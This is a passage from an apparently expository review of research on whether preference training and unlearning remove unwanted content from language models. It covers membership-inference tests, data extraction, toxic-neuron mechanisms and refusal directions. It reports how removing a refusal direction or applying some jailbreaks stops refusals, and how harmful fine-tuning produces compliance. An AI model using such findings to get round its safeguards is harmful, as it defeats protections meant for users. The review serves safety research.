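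| Data | Model | Preferred, DPO | Rejected, DPO | Pair, DPO | Rejected, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Mistral-7B | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.932 | 0.520 |
| Stack Exchange | GPT-2 | 0.824 | 0.749 | 0.899 | 0.510 |
| Stack Exchange | GPT-2 XL | 0.858 | 0.788 | 0.928 | 0.509 |
| IMDB | Mistral-7B | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| IMDB | GPT-2 | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0.771 | 0.511 |
| IMDB | GPT-2 XL | 0.623 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.579 |

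On Stack Exchange data, the test correctly distinguished rejected answers from unseen ones about three times in four after DPO, but its accuracy was close to chance after PPO. Feng and colleagues had expected this difference.

Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker IMDB results to the easier task. Mistral-7B distinguished preferred from rejected texts with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of the first pass through the training data. DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the wording of those pairs has little effect on the parameters.

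Older tests that use only the trained model's probabilities, without a reference model, did much worse on the rejected Stack Exchange answers. For Mistral-7B, perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.586, and a method based on each text's least likely tokens gave 0.632. The reference model did not have to be the exact model from which DPO started. The researchers also tested OpenLLaMA models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, using each as the reference for the other, and got AUROCs of 0.673 and 0.732 for rejected answers.

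In GPT-2 models trained on IMDB, longer preferred answers were easier to detect and longer rejected ones were harder. This length effect still lacks a good explanation. Feng and colleagues point out that the preferred answers appeared in both SFT and DPO, and the rejected ones only in DPO. Dividing by the SFT model's probability should therefore cancel part of the signal from long preferred answers, but that would make them harder to detect, the opposite of what happened.

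### How much of the trace comes from the rejected text

Feng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.61 for rejected answers in the SFT version of Mistral-7B, which had trained on the questions and preferred answers but never on the rejected ones. Training on a question and one of its answers may have changed the probability of another answer to the same question, or the two groups of texts may have differed from the start. In either case, an AUROC above 0.5 on this test doesn't show that a model has trained on the rejected text.

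The members and non-members came from separate parts of the same Stack Exchange collection, which is better than comparing old texts with new ones. PPO gave near-chance results on the same two groups, which also suggests that differences between the groups do not explain the 0.76 after DPO. A stronger check would be to test, as Zhang and colleagues did, whether classifiers can distinguish the groups using only the texts.

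The direction of the scores is harder to verify. Feng and colleagues report no AUROC below 0.5, even for the perplexity test on rejected answers. That test normally treats low perplexity as a sign of membership, and DPO should raise the perplexity of rejected answers, so some of these values should have fallen below 0.5. The researchers may have chosen whichever direction worked better for each score. If so, even a useless test would usually score slightly above 0.5, and the 0.52 after PPO would not be evidence of a trace.

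Subtracting the rejected answer's ratio raised the AUROC for whole pairs to 0.932, from 0.803 for the preferred answer alone. This supports the expectation that DPO makes rejected answers less likely, since the increase would be hard to explain if training had made them more likely.

However, the pair score reveals little about the content of a rejected answer. If the preferred goldfish poem has gained 4 nats and the rejected one has lost 16, the ratios are about 55 and 0.0000001. Their difference would be almost the same if the rejected poem had lost 8 nats or 80. The score probably separates training pairs from unseen pairs because the model has learned which answer won in the training pairs, whereas in unseen pairs the answer with fewer votes may gain as much as the other. The model could learn which answer won without storing much of the losing one.

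An AUROC around 0.76 is also less useful than it sounds for judging a single text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of training before post-training for OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the training data. The released model, which had trained on the same data without these insertions, served as the control.

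For new documents that the model had seen once, comparing the two models' likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.767, almost the same as for rejected answers in Mistral-7B. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of unseen documents, the test caught just 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on. Pooling evidence across 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on the collection. If traces of rejected answers behave similarly, it should be much easier to show that developers used a certain preference dataset than to show that one particular answer was in it.

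The experiment also shows how much the matched unseen texts matter. The inserted documents included many arXiv papers, and arXiv papers the model had never seen also became more likely, by 0.042 nats per token on average. Training on a paper raised its likelihood by only 0.023 nats per token more than its unseen partner's.

Banaei and colleagues then trained both models with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, after which 89% of the average difference between inserted documents and their partners remained. The inserted documents were ordinary training text rather than rejected answers, so the result shows only that preference training left most of an earlier statistical trace in place.

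### What passes through a reward model

The near-chance results after PPO apply to the language model. The reward model trains directly on rejected answers, and it does memorize something about them. To measure this, researchers use counterfactual memorization, which compares models that trained on an example with models that did not. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. For a pair of responses, they define counterfactual memorization as

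$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair held out}\big]$$

where $p(y^+\succ y^-)$ is the probability that a reward model gives to the correct ranking. Most pairs had a higher probability of correct ranking when they were in the training data, although large differences were rare.

Much of what the reward models memorized had little to do with the quality of the answers. In one dataset of responses from 21 chat models, the reward models learned to favor the style of certain chat models, then memorized cases where a usually popular one had lost. They also memorized easy pairs, where the user had clearly preferred one answer, more than difficult ones. In all these cases the reward models memorized rankings, and they cannot write a rejected answer, so the language model would have to recover the text from scores alone.

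In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a reward model's training data reaches the language model. They split each example into a prompt and a target. They counted an example as memorized if a model trained on it, always choosing the most likely next token, completed the prompt with the target and a model not trained on it did not. The completion could differ from the target by up to 10% in normalized edit distance, a measure of how many characters have to change.

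Pappu and colleagues used one control model that had trained on none of the test examples, because training a new one for each example would have taken too much compute. They also excluded targets that were shorter than ten tokens or closely resembled something in the prompt, since a model could complete these correctly without having memorized them.

The test examples were short Python programs that Google's Gemini Ultra generated around an invented library called "legitimate_crypto". The main set contained 3,562 programs, with one randomly chosen line in each as the target. Pappu and colleagues used this set for direct fine-tuning, for training a reward model that then guided reinforcement learning, and for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

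| Use of the examples | Language model | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

Language models trained with IPO memorized about as much as those fine-tuned directly, while language models trained with a reward model memorized hardly any of the reward model's training examples. The comparison is not exact, since the IPO runs used different language models. Memorization of the reward model's training data was also very low with larger reward and language models, and in tests on ordinary conversations.

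Pappu and colleagues labelled every program in the main set positive. They expected text with a positive label to be the most likely to reappear. The 18.2% and 19.5% are therefore rates at which the models reproduced code that IPO had made more likely, and do not measure memory of rejected text. Each IPO pair also needs a rejected response, but neither the main text nor the IPO appendix describes the rejected responses used here. For another dataset, the researchers made negative examples by attaching code from an unrelated program, and they may have done the same here.

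A second set of programs, each of which opened a file, did contain negative examples. In 1,489 of them, Pappu and colleagues replaced the file path with an invented one that resembled private information, usually including a person's name, and labelled the program positive. Another 1,503 programs kept their original paths and got a negative label. The researchers measured only how often the models reproduced the invented paths: 50% after direct fine-tuning, 0.6% after IPO and zero after reinforcement learning with the reward model. The same measurement on the 1,503 original paths would have tested memory of rejected text.

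In one failed run, Pappu and colleagues used only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the language model ended up answering every prompt with "#", the character that begins a comment in Python. Between 40% and 50% of the lines in the main set were comments, so the reward model had probably learned to score comments highly. The language model then picked up this general rule from the reward model without reproducing any particular program.

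Pappu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning removes text that a model memorized earlier. After SFT, a model had memorized 319 examples from the main set, and it still reproduced 43% to 47% of them after reinforcement learning on other data. It may still have the rest memorized too, because the test checks only the model's single most likely completion and would count a memorized example as lost if it ranked second.

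A likelihood test can also miss effects of reinforcement learning. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with verifiable rewards on problems from an evaluation set. The models behaved differently on these problems, but their likelihoods did not make the problems easier to identify as training data. Feng and colleagues' near-chance results for PPO therefore rule out a large trace of the preference data in the model's likelihoods, but not every influence of that data on the model.

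### Extracting post-training data

A model's developers may worry more about someone extracting the training text than about someone detecting traces of it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that extraction can be easy. They gave a model only the tokens that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Models usually encounter these tokens only in post-training, so the continuation tends to resemble post-training data. The method requires control over the exact input, which users have with open models but not with most commercial services.

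Barbero and colleagues sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 13B and searched its 939,000 SFT examples for the closest match to each. They compared texts with an embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They found many near-copies and estimated that ordinary string comparison would have missed at least nine-tenths of them. In one case, the model reproduced the problem, correct answer and working of an arithmetic question from the training data but gave different wrong options.

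The extracted data was also useful for training. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 generated examples did roughly as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original SFT data, but was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

Barbero and colleagues also extracted reinforcement learning data. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on questions with known answers, reproduced some of these questions word for word, then reasoned its way to the correct answer. Training had made the model more likely to generate many of the questions, in some cases raising the probability from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. This surprised the researchers because the PPO objective rewards answers and does not directly train the model to write questions. They did not identify the mechanism.

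None of the extracted data was identifiably rejected text. For OLMo 2, the researchers studied the SFT data and did not try to extract the 378,000 examples from the DPO stage that followed. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, they searched a dataset of questions and correct answers. The wrong answers penalized in training were the model's own samples, so they were not in that dataset.

Free sampling is a poor way to look for suppressed text because it mostly produces what the model is likely to write. A better test would be to give the model the first half of a rejected answer and check whether it completes the rest, since DPO can leave that ability almost intact. The results would need to be compared with those from a model that was never exposed to that answer.

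### Newer tests of preference data

Work from 2026 has improved some parts of the design but mostly tests whether the model trained on the complete pair, as the following two studies do. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* follows Feng and colleagues' method, using 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 held-out pairs from conversations in the OpenAssistant dataset. It found that training on synthetic pairs instead of the private originals brought detection close to guessing. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) matches members and non-members by source where possible, and counts a pair as a member only if the model processed it during the 100 steps of DPO.

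The attack in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tries to recover only the preference label. The attacker already has both answers and compares the aligned model with one that was not trained on the labels to guess which answer the dataset marks as preferred. The attack could succeed even if the aligned model stored none of the rejected answer's text.

Dai and colleagues also looked for traces of post-training data inside Tulu 3, another open model. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activations and obtained AUROCs of at most about 0.55 for one source of conversations and 0.61 for another. These are weak signals, and the test did not single out rejected answers.

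Feng and colleagues' figures therefore remain the main evidence on rejected answers scored separately. Researchers could make the test more specific by using Stack Exchange, where many questions have more than two answers. They could use one low-voted answer as the rejected response in DPO and hold out another low-voted answer to the same question. If DPO lowered the likelihood of the first answer more than that of the second, on average over many questions, the difference would come from the rejected text itself and not from the question or the preferred answer.

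## What changes inside the network

Besides examining likelihoods and generated text, researchers can compare a model's parameters and internal activity before and after DPO. In the most detailed studies, which concern toxic language, DPO left the parts of the network that promote toxic text almost unchanged and mainly altered how strongly those parts were activated.

### The residual stream and its neurons

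For each position in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. A layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the residual stream is the hidden embedding $\mathbf h$ that the model turns into logits. In GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, the list has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 layers.

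An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $\mathbf k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $\mathbf v_i$, which determines what it adds to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf h)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf v_i,\qquad a_i=s\big(\langle\mathbf k_i,\mathbf h\rangle\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $s$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Key and value vectors are parameters, so only training changes them, while activations vary with the input text.

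If we ignore later layers, a neuron with activation $a_i$ and value vector $\mathbf v_i$ adds $a_i\langle\mathbf W_z,\mathbf v_i\rangle$ to the logit of a token $z$, where $\mathbf W_z$ is the token's unembedding. If the inner product is 3 for some insult, an activation of 0.8 adds 2.4 to the insult's logit, which makes the insult eleven times as likely relative to a token the neuron doesn't affect. With the same value vector but an activation of 0.1, the neuron adds 0.3 and makes the insult only about a third more likely.

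Researchers often use a linear probe to look for a property in the residual stream. The probe is a classifier that multiplies the activations by one list of weights, adds up the results and makes a yes-or-no prediction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

### Vectors that promote toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2 medium using a collection of 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 of the model's roughly 98,000 value vectors that had the highest cosine similarity to the probe's weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

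Many of these vectors promote recognizable kinds of abuse. One in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward", and others mainly promote swear words. To check that the vectors affect what GPT-2 writes, the researchers subtracted a scaled vector from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text. The average score from an automated toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted one value vector, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's weights.

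The DPO prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, and the preferred response to each was GPT-2's ordinary continuation. The rejected response was a toxic continuation, which the researchers generated with PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to shift a model's activations as it writes. They used their toxicity probe as the classifier. They made 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,700.

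This way of making the pairs limits what the experiment can show about retention. The rejected responses came from GPT-2 itself, steered along a direction already present in its activations, so they could contain little that was new to it. The experiment therefore tests whether DPO removes a capability the model already had, not whether a model learns new content from rejected text.

### What DPO changed

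DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed its parameters. Lee and colleagues report that every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO.

The toxic neurons' activations fell because the residual stream, by the time it reached them, had shifted slightly in a direction that their key vectors responded to less. Many small changes to value vectors in earlier layers added up to this shift. Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction, but they still contributed to the shift because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses it. The researchers describe the shift as an offset that lets the model bypass the regions where toxic neurons activate.

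When the experiment was repeated on Llama 2 7B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138. Again the parameters barely changed, but there was no comparable offset. Each activation in Llama 2 is the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate. After DPO, both terms were smaller for the toxic neurons.

The researchers brought toxicity back without further training by strengthening the response of a few toxic neurons. GPT-2's toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. Llama 2's rose to 0.244 at most, reversing about half of the reduction. Either the intervention missed some of the relevant neurons in Llama 2, or DPO had also reduced toxicity in some other way.

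The figure of 0.99 needs some care because the training settings more or less guaranteed that the parameters would stay close to where they began. The learning rate was one millionth, and 6,700 pairs in batches of four make fewer than 1,700 steps. The optimizer moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so even a parameter that always moved in the same direction would have travelled only about 0.002. Lee and colleagues suggest another reason for the small change, which is that preference training penalizes distance from the reference model. They contrast their result with earlier work by Samyak Jain and colleagues, in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced localized "wrappers" in late layers.

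A high cosine similarity is evidence that the old vectors survived, but it doesn't show that training stored nothing new from the rejected responses. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length. Much smaller changes were enough to alter GPT-2's behaviour, and hundreds of millions of slightly altered parameters can hold a great deal of information.

### A closer look at the neurons

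A team that included Lee later found the account of bypassed toxic neurons incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B on the same preference pairs. The value vectors before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The learning rate was ten times as high as in the first study, but the training also included an added penalty for drifting from the original model.

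The team used activation patching to measure how much of DPO's effect came from the toxic neurons. They ran each original model with the activations of chosen neurons fixed at their average values from the DPO-trained version. If quieter toxic neurons fully explained the effect, this should have lowered toxicity as much as DPO did. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe achieved 23.9% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the study, measured changes along the probe's direction and put the share at 31.8%. The share depends on the method but was below half in every measurement.

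To find the rest of the effect, Yang, Sondej and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron wrote in the toxic direction after DPO:

$$d_i=\big\langle a_i\mathbf v_i-a_i'\mathbf v_i',\ \mathbf u\big\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and the primes mark values after DPO. For 52% to 58% of all neurons, $d_i$ was positive, meaning they contributed less toxicity after DPO. The remaining neurons contributed more. DPO's effect is the net result of these two large, opposing sets of changes.

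The team sorted the neurons with positive $d_i$ into four groups, based on whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. The table gives toxicity scores as they patched one group after another. They used a different detector from the first study, so the GPT-2 scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
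|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also: away from toxicity, negative activation | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also: towards toxicity, negative activation | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Full DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

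Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. It could outperform DPO because it left out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic. Patching only those neurons raised GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.853.

The researchers also report that each group's activations shifted according to which way its value vectors pointed. This follows from how they defined the groups, which included only neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen. Since the value vectors barely changed, a neuron pointing towards toxicity could qualify only if its activation fell, and one pointing away only if its activation rose. Across all neurons, changes in activation barely correlated with alignment to the probe, and the researchers describe the shifts as largely random. The patching results are better evidence because they show that the changes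 affect what the models write.

A single probe may also be too simple a measure of toxicity. When the team split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, roughly for crude swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about three-quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) likewise finds several distinct toxic directions across GPT-2's layers. The four groups therefore depend on treating toxicity as a single direction.

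Both studies found that the vectors promoting toxic text survive DPO and that small changes throughout the network reduce how much the model uses them. They differ on how much the toxic neurons matter. The first study restored GPT-2's toxicity by strongly amplifying a few neurons, but this doesn't settle the question, because such amplification can add as much toxicity as DPO removed elsewhere.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues also reproduced DPO's effect without training. They shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, away from the probe's direction for toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as much as after DPO in all four models, with some loss in a measure of general text quality. In another version, they replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five offensive words and five friendly ones, such as "thanks" and "peace". When they edited 60% of the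 neurons this way, toxicity scores fell to between 0.162 and 0.258, close to the results of DPO.

This bears on retention, although the researchers had a different purpose. Ten words cannot convey the content of 24,576 rejected continuations, so a model's toxicity can fall about as much as it does under DPO without the model storing that content. A model trained with DPO may still have stored some of it, but neither study tested for this.

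### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Safety training often aims to make models refuse dangerous requests rather than use milder language. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in chat models by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction could reflect recognition of harm, a tendency to refuse, or both.

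Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by reading the activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. When the model mistakenly accepted harmful instructions, the activations at the first position resembled those of other harmful instructions, while the activations at the second resembled those of harmless instructions it had accepted. The activations therefore reflected harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would accept or refuse at the second.

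Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless instruction made the models refuse. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, which the models were to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless instructions from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

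The change to "Certainly" is good evidence of a separate harmfulness signal, because a direction that merely triggered refusals would not produce that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence because it is close to a refusal itself, so the refusal direction could have pushed the model towards it whether or not the model judged the request harmful. A reader raised a related objection under a post about the paper, and the authors replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly triggering refusal words.

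Later studies differ on how separate the harm and refusal signals are. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports separable directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal, and reports a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities between harm and refusal directions of 0.76 to 0.97 of the ceiling for its measurements. These results don't strictly contradict one another, because the studies used different models and partly different definitions of the refusal signal. But "separately" is probably too strong as a general description.

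Several results show that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model processed the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact. Others suppressed the harmfulness signal at that stage, but it reappeared once the model was writing its harmful answer. Training the model to activate both signals together on harmful input made jailbreaks succeed four to five times less often.

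Models can also still recognize harmful requests after training that removes their refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples until they complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in a test. Probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers. The team acknowledges that, because they trained new probes after fine-tuning, this shows that the information was still available but not that the original safety mechanism was intact.

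### Does avoidance require a representation?

One could argue from these findings that aligned models must retain bad content, because a model cannot avoid something unless it represents it somewhere. That premise is reasonable for a model that avoids bad content selectively. If a model refuses harmful requests and answers similar harmless ones, its activations must distinguish the two. A model that avoids content indiscriminately doesn't need to make that distinction. In one of the failed reinforcement learning runs by Pappu and colleagues, the model answered every prompt with "#", which would avoid harmful text without any representation of harm.

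If a model represents harm, it need not have learned to do so from rejected answers. Lee and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on GPT-2 before DPO, so the model already distinguished toxic text from other text. Its pretraining data presumably contained plenty of both.

The largest gap in the argument is that recognizing content does not require the ability to produce it. The toxicity probe for GPT-2 can classify comments without being able to write them. Its direction is a list of 1,024 numbers, which takes up about four kilobytes at the usual four bytes per number. That is far too little to hold the half a million comments used to train the probe.

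A probe that recognizes a kind of text can help a language model produce it. Lee and colleagues generated their rejected responses this way, using a probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. This worked because GPT-2 could already write such text. A probe that recognizes dangerous chemistry in general could not supply a reaction temperature that the model had never learned.

A finer recognizer could reveal the temperature, because anyone who can query a program that accepts only the correct value can try values until it accepts one. Finding a long secret this way is much easier if the recognizer judges each part rather than only the whole text. A program that only accepts or rejects complete passwords would be little help with Roger's 16-token passwords, which have about $4\times10^{22}$ possible values. But a language model scores every token in turn, and Roger noted that abnormally low scores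 might reveal a secret. Someone looking for those scores would have to compare only 26 candidates at each of 16 positions, or 416 in all.

The argument therefore applies only to details that training required the model to distinguish. These can range from the topic of a request, which a model can often recognize from the prompt alone, to the registration number that distinguishes one goldfish poem from another. An accurate harmfulness probe does not show how much of this detail the model had to distinguish.

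### What has been confirmed on newer models

The toxic value vectors were in GPT-2 and Llama 2 before DPO began, so their survival is evidence only that the models kept a capability they already had. Yang, Sondej and colleagues extended the main finding to three more recent models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but they used the same toxicity data and started from pretrained models rather than finished chat assistants. Results from Llama 2 had already shown that how DPO reduces the activity of toxic neurons can differ between models.

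Studies of other models also support the separation of harmfulness from refusal. Chua and colleagues also examined models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* includes models from the Gemma 4 family. These studies examine finished chat models, so they don't show how much of the harmfulness signal existed before safety training.

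Toxicity is also unusually easy to analyse this way, because much of it consists of individual words, and a single value vector can promote a word directly. A dangerous procedure depends on the order and combination of many ordinary words, so researchers could not find it by looking for neurons that favour offensive vocabulary. It would be harder to show that a network had retained or lost such a procedure. Roger's passwords would be a better starting point for finding newly learned content, because the researcher knows exactly which strings to look for.

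## Unlearning studies: suppressed or removed

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen content from a model, such as private data, copyrighted books or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Like preference training, most unlearning methods show the model unwanted text and make it less likely to produce that text. Because the goal is removal, researchers have tested for what remains much more thoroughly than they have after preference training.

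The models in these studies first learned the content through pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The results are therefore evidence about whether training against content removes it, but not about whether a model can learn new content from text that training has only made less likely.

### DPO with only the rejected half

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Developers collect the texts they want the model to lose, called the forget set, and adjust the parameters to lower the log-likelihood of those texts. A log-likelihood has no lower limit, so the updates continue at full strength even after a text has become extremely unlikely. The model soon starts to answer every question with gibberish.

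Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a method of the same name (NPO) to prevent this collapse. They treat each text in the forget set as a rejected response with no preferred partner. Dropping the preferred response from the DPO loss and rescaling the result gives

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_{\mathrm F}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)\big)\Big]$$

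where $\mathcal D_{\mathrm F}$ is the forget set and $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is again the number of nats by which training has raised or lowered the log-probability of $y$. The reference model is the model before unlearning. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_{\mathrm F}}\Big[2\,\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

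Gradient ascent has the same gradient as NPO, but without the factor $2\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta(y))$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is 0.24 after the text's log-probability falls by 20 nats and 0.013 after it falls by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays close to 1 through larger falls, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

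NPO's weight depends only on the text being unlearned, whereas DPO's depends on the gap between two responses. Neither weight measures whether the content remains in the model. NPO's weight is close to zero once the text's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, but in a long text, a fall of that size can leave individual tokens fairly likely.

NPO also doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so developers usually add a retain loss, which is ordinary training on text that the model should still know. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this combination on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on all 200, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they targeted 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed the benchmark's test of forgetting while largely preserving the model's other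 abilities. The model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with wrong facts. Models trained with DPO tended to say "I don't know" even to common-knowledge questions.

### The retrained-model standard

Researchers usually consider unlearning successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set, the data it is supposed to forget. The retrained model serves as a control that never saw that data. Retraining takes too much compute when the data comes from pretraining, but the TOFU benchmark uses fictional authors that the model learns about only in fine-tuning, so researchers can create the control by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set.

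TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models' scores on the forgotten questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. But such a value means only that the test found no clear difference, which can happen simply because there were too few questions. The test also compares only the models' behaviour, so two models could pass it while storing different information.

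Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the weights instead. One of their examples is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the model has learned it, and $U$ the unlearning process. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

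$$I\big(U(\theta),\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could practically guess from general knowledge.

An even stricter standard, which *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls deep unlearning, also requires that the model cannot infer the fact from what it retains. A model retrained without "Ben is Anna's child" can fail this test if its training data still includes "Anna is Ben's mother", because it can infer the first fact from the second.

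Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real language model, so researchers look for signs of it. Some rephrase the questions or translate them into another language. A correct answer to a new wording shows that the knowledge has survived, but a wrong answer may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong wording. Linear probes can find information in a model's activations but, as Deeb and Roger point out, can miss information that is present only in the weights. Probes did poorly on models trained with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that scrambles the activations for unwanted text. Jailbreaks could still get the knowledge out of such models.

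In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the model after unlearning to see how quickly the content returns. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, made a model worse at Python questions, then fine-tuned it on the forgotten questions with their correct answers. Accuracy rose again, which they interpret as evidence that the knowledge had not been completely erased. But fine-tuning can also teach, so a model that had lost the knowledge completely could have learned it again from those answers.

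Fine-tuning a retrained model in the same way helps to separate the two explanations. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers rapidly recovered the forgotten content when fine-tuned on the forget set. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, though not as well as retraining.

### Separating recovery from teaching

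Deeb and Roger apply unlearning to a set of facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. They then fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts and ask it about the remaining fifth. If the model can answer those questions again, the knowledge must have still been in its weights, and the fine-tuning has only undone a general tendency to withhold such answers.

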